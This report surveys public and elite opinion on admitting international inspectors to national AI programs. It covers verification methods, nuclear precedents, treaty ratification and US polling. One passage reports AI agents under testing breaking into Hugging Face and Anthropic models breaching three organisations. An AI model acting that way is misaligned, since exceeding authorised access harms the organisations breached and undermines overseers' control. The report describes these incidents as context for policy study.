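# Public and elite opinion on accepting international inspection of national AI programs

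## What would inspection of AI programs involve, and whose consent would it need?

In an international inspection, foreign or international officials check inside a country that it is keeping an agreement. They may visit sites, check documents and interview people. Governments have accepted such inspections for nuclear material, chemical plants and missile factories. No government has yet accepted them for artificial intelligence, though researchers have drafted agreements that depend on them and pollsters have begun asking citizens about bodies that might carry them out. Inspections would cover a country's national AI program, meaning the large AI projects on its territory, whether the state or a private company runs them.

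Suppose the United States and China both came to fear that the next AI systems might help terrorists build weapons or slip out of human control, and agreed to keep the training of new systems below a certain size. Each would still have a reason to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them strategically behind. Such an agreement would therefore need verification, meaning ways to find out whether each state keeps its word. These include satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers, some of which a rival can use without asking anyone. Inspection is also a form of verification, but it requires the host state to let inspectors in.

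Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement, seven of which include on-site inspectors. They considered only technical feasibility, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise assume strong political will. So a fair amount has been written about what inspectors could do, but much less about whether anyone would admit them.

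### A visit to a data centre

In a hypothetical inspection, the site is a data centre (a building full of computers) that holds 50,000 specialised AI chips. The host country has promised that nobody on its soil will train a model above an agreed size. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model. Some weeks before the inspection, the government declared the site's address and handed over a list of its chips.

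Inspectors would start by counting chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest giving each chip a unique identifier, which inspectors would match against the declared list. Scher and Thiergart propose checking a random sample rather than all 50,000 chips. If one chip in a hundred were missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one gap about 95 times out of 100. Cameras left on site would show whether chips are moved between visits.

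The count establishes where the chips are, but it is harder to establish what they have been doing, so inspectors turn to the operator's training records and activity logs. A chip running for an hour uses one chip-hour, so 50,000 chips can supply 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records account for 35 million of these and a forbidden training run would need at least five million, the remaining one million are too few for such a run. The method works only if the records are accurate, so Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors re-run some of the declared jobs and check whether the results match.

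Inspectors would also interview engineers, who know what they worked on and may fail to keep a shared cover story consistent. Baker and colleagues count interviews among the simpler methods with stronger precedents, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how well the people involved in a violation can lie.

A company under inspection would worry about its secrets. The model, training data and code are worth a great deal, and an inspector from a rival state might steal them. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose limited access, enough to confirm that no forbidden training took place but too little to show exactly what the chips were working on. Jobs would be re-run in a separate data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart describe as a tall order. They judge physical inspection technically feasible today but politically difficult because of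 the access it demands.

A visit like this one covers only a site that the government has declared, so it cannot find hidden ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably pick out facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 high-end chips) but may miss smaller ones. For this reason, six of the eight proposals they compared add challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Consenting to scheduled visits at listed addresses is a much smaller concession than consenting to surprise visits anywhere, and a pollster who writes only "inspections" leaves respondents to guess which kind is meant.

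### The nuclear agency as a model

Poll questions that offer a model for AI oversight usually use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency dates from 1957 and carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Each state gives the agency a confidential, itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility, and inspectors visit to take their own measurements. Analysts compare the list with the measurements, add information from open sources, and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

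Nuclear inspectors' access depends on which agreements a state has signed. The basic agreement opens declared sites, and the Additional Protocol also allows short-notice visits to undeclared places. States negotiate these terms. Reuters' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* describes a draft under which Saudi Arabia would admit inspectors at short notice, but only to covered sites and with at least 24 hours' warning, or two hours if they are already on site.

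The five states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, let the IAEA inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. An "IAEA for AI" with real access to American and Chinese AI companies would therefore require more of both governments than the IAEA does.

Inspectors might work for one of the treaty's parties rather than a neutral agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties sent their own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties among many states relied on an institution's inspectors in 47 percent of cases. This record suggests that a deal between only the United States and China would be more likely to send Chinese officials than international civil servants to an American data centre.

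Many proposals mention an international oversight body, which several states would set up to write AI rules, monitor compliance or carry out inspections. Some of these bodies would only set standards or publish reports. Approval of such a body is therefore weak evidence of support for inspection, unless the pollster told respondents that it could send inspectors.

### Who would have to agree

A state binds itself to a treaty by ratifying it, and in many countries the legislature votes first. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. If all 100 are present, that takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty. The Senate has approved some inspection treaties and rejected at least one. Inspectors would also need a right of entry under American law, which requires an ordinary statute passed by a majority in both the House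 and the Senate, although in practice most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, either on his own authority or with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses. A 1961 law mostly rules out acting on his own authority for arms, because it forbids the government to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or further legislation. Whether a privately owned AI model counts as an armament is an open question. A deal that skips Congress is also easier to leave. President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

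The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the smaller body that meets between the legislature's annual sessions, decides whether China ratifies treaties and important agreements. Approval requires a majority of all its members, and the president then ratifies the agreement. The Communist Party's leadership settles the matter before the vote, and the committee very rarely rejects its proposals.

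In Britain's parliamentary system, a 2010 act requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, after which it may ratify without a vote if neither house has objected. If the House of Commons objects, the government can give its reasons and start another 21-day period, and the Commons can object again, in principle indefinitely. International inspectors would also need legislation giving them the right to enter private premises, as the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 did for chemical weapons inspectors. A government with a solid majority would normally secure both ratification and the legislation.

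### How opinion reaches the decision

Public opinion affects these procedures most directly through legislators' votes, and most strongly in the US Senate, where a minority can block approval. A national majority for inspection would not guarantee approval if voters in 17 states firmly opposed it, because those states' 34 senators would be enough to block it. National polls provide little information about voters in those states.

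Leaders also look ahead to elections, where the effect of public opinion depends on salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote or judge a government. A proposal that 70 percent mildly favour can lose a president more votes than it gains if the other 30 percent are angry and remember it. China's leaders face no competitive national election, so any such pressure there has to come through their wish to avoid public discontent.

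Companies' consent matters too, because they own the buildings, keep the logs and employ the engineers. Krawec notes that voluntary reporting to a verification scheme depends on firms' consent, and thinks some might give it to head off stricter laws. Firms can also oppose a proposal well before inspections begin. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists in Washington defeated a push for AI regulation by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Even after a treaty is ratified, a company can refuse to let inspectors in. Under the American law that implements the chemical weapons treaty, the government then seeks a warrant from a judge.

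### What the surveys can measure

The surveys in this field use three kinds of question, and each kind leaves something out. The examples here are invented.

In a support-or-oppose question, the pollster describes one proposal: "Would you support or oppose an agreement that lets international inspectors visit American AI data centres?" The results are easy to report, but respondents can also express support easily, because doing so requires nothing of them and they haven't been told of any drawbacks.

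A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two options, such as "Should the United States accept inspectors if China does the same, or keep all foreign inspectors out, even if that means no agreement?" This makes the tradeoff explicit. But the result depends heavily on how the pollster words the rejected option, and respondents who would accept inspectors only under other conditions must pick an option they don't support or skip the question.

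In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which lets the researcher isolate the effect of each feature. A respondent might choose between an agreement with United Nations inspectors, a month's notice and China taking part, and one without inspectors or China, then see several more pairs. If agreements with inspectors win 45 percent of their comparisons and agreements without them win 55 percent, inspectors reduce an agreement's chance of being chosen by ten percentage points, averaged across the other features. The 45 percent does not measure support, because respondents had to choose one agreement from each pair even if they disliked both.

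Few surveys ask about inspection itself, though one from the University of Maryland does. Far more ask about regulating AI in general, and their results don't necessarily show support for inspectors. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from around the world and found broad support for regulating AI but little trust in either companies or governments to do it well. People who distrust their own government may distrust inspectors from a foreign government more.

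Existing rules also require much less of companies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and Britain relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a stricter domestic precedent in American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless federal inspectors are on site. But those inspectors answer to the US government. The precedent shows that private firms can operate with officials on the premises every day, but not whether voters would accept officials who answer to a foreign or international body. A survey question about domestic rules cannot measure sovereignty-based opposition, which is the objection that such a body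 would gain authority over matters the nation should decide itself.

A survey by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, shows that people can consider oversight of advanced AI important without having a view on whom to trust with the systems. RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults on its own panel in March and April 2025. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78 percent rated it at least 6 out of 10 in importance that "a responsible entity (such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization)" oversee the most capable systems. Asked next whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more respondents chose "none of the above" than any other answer, which the researchers interpret largely as having no opinion. Somewhat encouragingly for supporters of international bodies, each extra point of importance that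 people gave to monitoring was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". But operating an AI system is different from inspecting one, and a person could welcome a multinational partnership that runs its own models and still object to its officials asking to see an American company's logs.

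## Do Americans say they would accept international inspection of American AI?

In February 2024, University of Maryland researchers described to American voters a treaty that would make countries disclose information about their large AI programs and let an international agency inspect them. Of those voters, 77 percent favoured the treaty. This is limited evidence of support for inspection, because the question itself did not mention inspection and voters had read only one argument against the treaty. The researchers did not repeat the question in their second survey in 2025. Most other poll questions asked of Americans about AI treaties do not mention inspectors.

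### The AI treaty in the Maryland survey

Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, use a method they call a policymaking simulation, more commonly known as a public consultation survey. Respondents read a briefing, rate arguments for and against a proposal, and only then decide. Experts from both sides of the debate reviewed the text beforehand, and the researchers revised it in response.

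The survey ran online from 16 to 23 February 2024 with 3,610 registered voters, and the researchers list no outside sponsor. Respondents came from a commercial panel that people choose to join, so they were not a random sample. The researchers weighted the answers by age, education, income, party and other traits to match registered voters, but weighting cannot correct for whatever makes people willing to join such a panel.

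The question about the AI treaty came at the end of a long questionnaire. Large majorities had already approved government tests and audits of AI programs, limits on faked videos and a new federal agency for AI. A randomly chosen two-thirds of the sample, about 2,400 people, then considered the AI treaty. Half of them had just considered a treaty on autonomous weapons that also provided for inspectors. By then, some respondents may have fallen into the habit of approving.

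The briefing told respondents that some experts fear large AI programs could escape human control and do massive harm, while others find those fears unrealistic and without evidence. It also said that people could hack or misuse powerful systems, and that more than half of the experts in one survey saw at least a five percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction.

Under the proposed treaty, member countries would agree on rules to ensure that people could always shut down large AI programs, that the programs were secure against hacking and misuse, and that they caused no major unintended problems. An international agency would "monitor and inspect" whether each country's projects followed the rules. Members would have to disclose information and accept inspections, and they would press other countries to do the same. The researchers compared this to existing treaties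 on nuclear and "biochemical" weapons. They did not mention that the AI treaty would open American sites to inspection on the same terms as other countries' sites, which the nuclear treaty does not do.

Respondents next read one argument for the treaty and one against it. The argument for it was that AI problems cross borders and no country can stop them alone. The questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2024), the Maryland group that ran the survey, shows that 85 percent found this argument convincing, and nearly half of all respondents found it very convincing.

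The argument against the treaty focused on inspection. According to this argument, AI is unlike nuclear weapons because private businesses mostly develop it and can do so almost anywhere, so the treaty would give a global agency "sweeping authority" to enter private companies and search what they own. The objection was that this power would violate national sovereignty and that the agency would surely abuse it. The argument was convincing to 58 percent of respondents, including 62 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats, but only 22 percent found it very convincing.

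At least 43 percent of respondents must have found both arguments convincing, since 85 percent were persuaded by one and 58 percent by the other. Only 23 percent opposed the treaty in the end, so at least a third of all respondents accepted the objection to foreign inspectors and still favoured the treaty. Steven Kull, who directs the Maryland group, drew a similar conclusion about regulation in general in the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), saying that Americans are wary of it but more wary of unconstrained AI.

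The sovereignty objection was not unusually strong for this survey either. The argument that corporate lobbyists could more easily capture a single federal AI agency convinced 61 percent of respondents, but 74 percent still favoured the agency. Respondents seem to have called any argument they thought had some merit "somewhat convincing".

The final vote was 77 percent in favour of the treaty and 23 percent against. Support was 84 percent among Democrats and 71 percent among both Republicans and independents. When the researchers grouped respondents by the partisan lean of their congressional district, support was 70 percent in very red (strongly Republican) districts and 79 percent in very blue (strongly Democratic) ones. It did not rise steadily across the four groups in between, and was highest, at 80 percent, in districts that lean slightly Republican. The researchers could place only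 72 percent of respondents in a district, so each group held perhaps 300 people, and any one district figure could easily be off by five points or more. Even so, the results give no sign of the regional opposition that 34 senators would need to block a treaty comfortably.

### What the 77 percent covers

Just before the vote, the researchers restated the proposal in a single sentence, saying that the United States was working with other nations "to create an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs". The final question used almost the same words. Neither mentioned the agency, the duty to disclose or the inspections, but the group's press release reported that 77 percent favoured an agency with authority to monitor and inspect.

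That reading is partly fair, because respondents had read about the inspections a minute or two earlier, along with an argument against them. But a voter who liked the common rules and disliked the inspectors had to give one answer to both, and the results don't show how many such voters there were. The question also asked about "working with other nations" to create a treaty, and people may approve of negotiations but dislike the treaty they produce.

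A second measure in the same survey suggests that some of the support was lukewarm. Respondents rated the treaty from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Two-thirds gave it more than 5, 17 percent gave it exactly 5, and 16 percent gave it less. Since 77 percent then voted in favour, about one respondent in ten must have backed a treaty they rated as tolerable at best.

The survey also left out two objections that would be prominent in any real debate about the treaty: that China might cheat while America complied, and that inspectors might steal American companies' secrets. It is hard to know how much either would have reduced support. The researchers did include the cheating argument when they asked about the weapons treaty. There, 54 percent found it convincing, but 81 percent still voted for the treaty.

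The Maryland respondents had to read an objection to inspection and judge it, so the 77 percent is better evidence of considered opinion than the same figure from a one-line question would be.

The Maryland survey is a much poorer guide to opinion during a campaign. Respondents read two paragraphs of similar length, without names attached, and nobody had a stake in their answers. In a ratification fight, a voter might hear one side's advertisement fifty times and never hear the other's. Voters would also hear from politicians, and many people base their view of an unfamiliar policy on the position of a trusted politician or party, which political scientists call an elite cue. No respondent knew whether their own party's leaders supported the treaty. An opponent would probably talk about Chinese officials walking through American data centres, which is much more vivid than a global agency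 with sweeping authority.

### The weapons treaty and the 2025 survey

Maryland's other treaty would ban weapons that use AI to choose and fire on targets without a human decision. Countries would have to tell a United Nations agency how they use AI in their weapons and let it inspect those weapons. On paper, this goes further than the AI treaty because inspectors would examine the American military's own equipment. In February 2024, 81 percent of registered voters favoured it, including 77 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats. For this treaty, the researchers repeated the inspection terms just before the vote, although the final question again left them out.

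The figure is weaker evidence of support for inspection than it seems. Respondents approved of a plan that included UN inspection of American weapons, but neither of the two arguments they were given against the treaty concerned inspectors. One was that AI weapons might kill fewer civilians and that countries outside the treaty, or cheating on it, would gain an advantage. The other was that existing treaties already protect civilians.

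The Maryland group ran a second AI survey from 30 July to 7 August 2025, with 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels. The questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes only one international proposal, the weapons treaty, and does not repeat the question about inspecting large AI programs. The 77 percent figure therefore comes from a single survey, now more than two and a half years old.

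Support for the weapons treaty fell from 81 to 74 percent between the two surveys. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a small decline, and a majority of every party still approved. But sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a seven-point drop, and support for the group's domestic oversight proposals hardly changed over the same period.

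| Proposal | All, 2024 and 2025 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before AI programs go into use | 81%, then 79% | 76%, then 84% | 88%, then 81% |
| Government audits of AI programs already in use | 77%, then 78% | 74%, then 82% | 82%, then 78% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 72%, then 74% | 67%, then 77% | 81%, then 76% |
| Weapons treaty with UN inspection | 81%, then 74% | 77%, then 75% | 85%, then 77% |

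Support for all four proposals fell among Democrats. Among Republicans, support for the three domestic proposals rose by eight to ten points, which kept the overall figures steady, but support for the treaty did not rise. One plausible reason is that the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in the meantime. Republicans may have become more willing to let the federal government check AI companies once their own party ran it, which would not make them more supportive of a UN agency.

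The change in who was surveyed probably matters too. The 2024 survey covered registered voters, while the 2025 survey covered all adults, including people who pay little attention to politics. Support for the treaty among independents fell from 78 to 63 percent, and in 2025 they were the least likely to have read or heard much about AI. Their drop may be due as much to the new sample as to people changing their minds.

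If support for the AI treaty had also fallen seven points, it would have been 70 percent in 2025. That figure is a guess, but support for the two treaties started only four points apart and both depended on an international agency, so it would be surprising if support for the AI treaty had not changed at all.

In the 2025 survey, "very red" refers to states rather than congressional districts, as it did in 2024. The 2025 category covers the quarter of respondents who live in the most Republican states, 71 percent of whom favoured the weapons treaty. This measure is more useful for judging the Senate, since senators represent whole states.

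### Questions that leave inspectors out

Opinion looks less settled when pollsters don't brief respondents first. The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, asked whether people supported an international treaty to ban any "smarter-than-human" AI. According to *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, a list kept by PauseAI, 49 percent supported it and 20 percent opposed it. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, and its list gives neither the poll's date nor the number of respondents.

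About 31 percent took neither side. Nearly all of Maryland's respondents chose a side after their briefing, but opposition was about the same in both surveys, at 20 and 23 percent. The briefing may have moved undecided people mostly towards support. This is only weak evidence, because the surveys asked about different proposals, a ban and a set of rules, and used different samples.

The AI Policy Institute is not a neutral sponsor. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI", and it has a sister organisation that lobbies for its policies. Its polls can still be honest, but it chooses which questions to ask. In its June 2024 poll, reported in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, half of voters chose an option in which America would use its lead to keep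 powerful AI out of every country's hands, through safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements". The wording makes the United States the enforcer, so a person could choose it without imagining anyone testing American systems on another country's behalf.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a more recent survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, finds that most voters favour safety measures and oppose both an outright ban and letting companies do as they choose. On the main safety questions, the parties differed by two to six points. *The AI Safety Majority*, also from the institute, adds that Democrats supported international coordination more than Republicans did, while Republicans favoured measures presented as security matters, such as export controls. That fits the 13-point gap between the parties on Maryland's AI treaty. It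 also suggests that Republicans might respond better to inspection presented as a way of catching China cheating than as a form of global cooperation, though the institute did not test this.

The RAND survey described its multinational option only as "a multinational partnership". Sargent and colleagues explain in their paper that such an arrangement might include an agency like the IAEA, with on-site inspections of the places where companies train their models. Respondents didn't see this explanation, so those who chose the option may have pictured inspectors, a shared laboratory or nothing in particular.

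In a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters between 10 and 14 September 2026, 82 percent supported common American and Chinese safety rules to reduce the risk of people using new technologies to make dangerous pathogens, according to 余's Chinese-language news report, *八成美國人贊成美中AI安全合作*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, and ReThink Media, a communications group, paid for the poll. Shared rules like these come closer to the kind of agreement that would need checking, but the report does not mention any question about how either country would check on the other.

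| Who asked, and when | What people judged | Is inspection in the wording? | Inspection of the United States? | Answer | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2024 | Working towards a treaty "to regulate large-scale AI programs" | In the briefing, but not in the final question | Only by implication, as one of the member nations | 77% favour, 23% oppose | The university group itself |
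| Program for Public Consultation, February 2024 | Working towards a treaty to "prohibit lethal autonomous weapons" | In the briefing and the summary before the vote, but not in the final question | Only by implication | 81% favour, 19% oppose | The university group itself |
| Program for Public Consultation, July to August 2025 | The same weapons treaty | As in 2024 | Only by implication | 74% favour, 26% oppose | The university group itself |
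| Sargent and colleagues, March to April 2025 | Whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" advanced AI | No | No | "None of the above" was the commonest answer | RAND |
| AI Policy Institute, undated, from PauseAI | A treaty to ban any "smarter-than-human" AI | No | No | 49% support, 20% oppose | AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter oversight |
| YouGov, September 2026, from 余 | Common US-China safety rules on engineered pathogens | Not in the news report | Not in the news report | 82% support | Nuclear Threat Initiative and ReThink Media |

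None of these wordings mentions inspectors visiting an American site or company. Maryland's argument against the AI treaty comes closest, with its reference to "a nation's private businesses", but respondents still had to infer that the nation could be their own. A pollster could resolve much of the uncertainty at little cost by adding a clause that lets foreign inspectors into American data centres to the question for half the sample. The gap between the two halves would show how much the clause reduces support.

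### After the summer of 2026

Several events in the summer of 2026 might have changed minds, because they gave real examples to voters who had thought of AI escaping control as science fiction. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

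In a Fox News poll from May, 77 percent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 84 percent wanted Congress to make sure somebody deals with the risk of losing control of AI, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

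Later polls found similar levels of support. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Quinnipiac University found that 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. El Balad's Arabic-language report on the poll, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, adds that 47 percent wanted development to slow down while powerful systems were assessed for safety and another 30 percent wanted it to pause, a total of 77 percent. An earlier YouGov poll listed by PauseAI found that 72 percent wanted AI to slow down, so opinion on speed may have been fairly steady.

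These comparisons are loose because each pollster asked a different question. They also had little room to show a rise, since about four in five Americans already favored caution in the spring. If the break-ins changed anything, it may have been how strongly people feel or how much the issue affects their vote. If Fox asked its question again, the 40 percent who called regulation "extremely" urgent in its poll would be a good baseline for measuring such a change.

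The later polls also don't show a shift towards international solutions. Quinnipiac asked about standards independent of the companies, not standards applied by foreign officials, and AP-NORC asked what the American government should do. In September, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarised a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. The YouGov question on shared rules with China, from the same month, comes closest to asking about a treaty. Its 82 percent result cannot show whether the events of July changed anyone's mind, because there is no earlier result for the same question.

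## Does American support hold up against rivalry with China?

In the University of Maryland's 2024 survey, 77 percent of voters favoured an AI treaty after reading about an agency that would carry out inspections. Two years later, Fox News found voters almost evenly divided over a much milder proposal. From 15 to 18 May 2026, its pollsters, a Democratic firm and a Republican firm, interviewed 1,002 registered voters picked at random from a national voter file. They asked whether "the United States should coordinate AI regulations with other countries" or "act independently" (Fox News, 2026), varying the order of the options and pressing anyone who answered "both" to pick one. Coordination got 51 percent and independence 49. With a margin of error of three points, either side could have had the majority.

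According to Fox News, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate, six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently, and independents were evenly split.

Rivalry with China does not easily explain the answers to Fox's question. Republicans do care more about it, but the question did not mention China, and the answers by age don't fit. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June. Of those aged 65 and over, 56 percent called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. If that concern drove the answers to Fox's question, older voters should have been much less willing to coordinate. They were slightly more willing, at 54 percent against 49 percent for the under-30s. The five-point difference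 may be noise, but even equal support would count against that explanation.

### Caution and cooperation are separate questions

Just before the question about other countries, Fox's interviewers asked what AI regulation should prioritise. Eighty percent of voters chose protecting the public "even if it slows innovation", and 19 percent chose promoting innovation at greater risk to the public. Since 49 percent then wanted the United States to act independently, at least 29 percent of all voters, more than a third of the cautious ones, must have wanted both cautious rules and independence. Among Republicans, 77 percent of whom put protecting the public first, the overlap must be at least about 37 percent. These voters want the United States to write its own careful rules rather than race.

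YouGov's September 2026 poll for the Nuclear Threat Initiative and ReThink Media seems to show the opposite. 余 reported that 79 percent said working with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear risks, AI development and bioterrorism served American national security. When they had to choose between cooperating with China to reduce AI risks and winning the AI race as soon as possible, 85 percent chose cooperation. Democrats were clearly more supportive, but about three-quarters of Republicans also supported cooperation, nearly twice the share of Republicans who chose coordination in the Fox poll.

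AI agents broke into Hugging Face between the two polls, so fear may have changed some minds. But voters were reluctant to race even before the break-in. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

The difference between the September and May polls probably comes more from the answer options. According to 余's Chinese-language account, voters could say that the United States should manage AI risks responsibly and work with China to reduce them, or that it should prioritize advancing AI as fast as possible. Neither option fitted a voter who wanted careful American rules without working with China, but the first was plainly closer. Fox's figures give a rough idea of how many such voters there might be. If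 36 percent of those who chose cooperation would have preferred careful rules made at home, only 54 percent of all voters would have stuck with cooperation, which is close to Fox's 51.

The 54 percent figure is a guess, since someone can want independent regulation and still want Washington to talk to Beijing about engineered diseases. But the arithmetic shows that both polls could be right if most Americans want caution and only about half want to pursue it with other countries.

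### How much Americans care about winning

Pew asked how important it is for the United States to lead in AI, but not what people would give up for that lead. Forty-three percent called it extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important, by 54 percent to 34 percent. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times carried in October, slightly under half of adults similarly called competing with China extremely or very important for the government, far fewer than said so of keeping AI under human control.

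In Gallup's poll, 79 percent of respondents called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Only a minority of Pew's respondents chose its top two answers, but adding those who chose "somewhat important" brings the total to 77 percent, close to Gallup's figure.

For judging support for an inspection agreement, the more useful polls measure how willing people are to risk the American lead for safety. In the Gallup poll, only 9 percent wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible at the cost of rules on safety and data security. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation in April even when the question warned that it might hand the lead to China. In 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 people for the AI Policy Institute, using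 five wordings of the argument that powerful AI is better in American hands than in Chinese ones. According to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, a majority rejected it in each wording.

Respondents split over slowing down in Politico's September 2026 poll, which was a harder test of support for caution because it raised the prospect of falling behind. Goddard notes that Donald Trump's voters in particular prioritized keeping the lead.

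In the same week, from 16 to 18 September, CBS News surveyed 2,051 adults. Its report, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most wanted companies to slow AI development without stopping it, but also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. A country that slows down alone will eventually lose ground to a rival that doesn't, so Americans can have both only if China slows down too. An agreement would aim to do roughly that, but it would satisfy Americans only if they believed China was keeping it.

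The best measure of how the China argument affects opinion comes from America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative group that surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from 11 to 14 May 2024. It asked whether they wanted policies for the fastest possible AI development or policies that would limit it. About two in three chose limits and 19 percent chose speed. The group then asked voters to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the question. This time 50 percent chose limits and 33 percent chose speed.

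That is a large shift for a single prompt. Some people may have changed their answer because they heard a warning and then the same question again, and guessed what the pollster expected. A real campaign could move more people by repeating the argument for months, or fewer, because politicians and companies have made the argument constantly since 2024 and may already have persuaded everyone it can persuade.

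| Poll | Who answered | What they weighed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| 余, on YouGov's poll of September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Managing AI risks and working with China, or advancing as fast as possible | 85% for working with China |
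| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | 2,000 registered voters | Limits or speed, after a prompt about China | 50% limits, 33% speed |
| Goddard, on Politico's poll of September 2026 | Sample size not in the summary | Slowing down and potentially falling behind, to reduce the risk | Split |
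| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Coordinating AI rules with other countries, or acting independently | 51% coordinate, 49% independently |

Support for caution shrinks as pollsters describe losing to China more concretely, but in none of these polls did most people choose to race. The May question is an exception to this pattern because it mentioned no downside to either option and still produced a near tie. This suggests that the main obstacle to public support for an international agreement may be that it is international.

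### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

Of these surveys, only RAND's, of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025, allows a comparison between worry about China and preferences for particular institutions. On a ten-point scale, 72 percent rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at 6 or higher, and 38 percent rated it 10. The same share, 72 percent, rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes this as "a resounding yes" to the idea that the United States must win in AI. Pew's 43 percent would not have supported that phrase, though the two surveys used different scales.

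RAND asked people whom they would trust to "manage and operate" such systems and gave them seven options in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an actual arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

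Sargent and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each trait or opinion relates to these choices while holding the others constant. The model compares every option with "none of the above". For each extra point of concern about China, the odds of choosing the US government rose by about 14 percent and the odds of choosing private firms by about 11 percent. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership fell by about 4 percent, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

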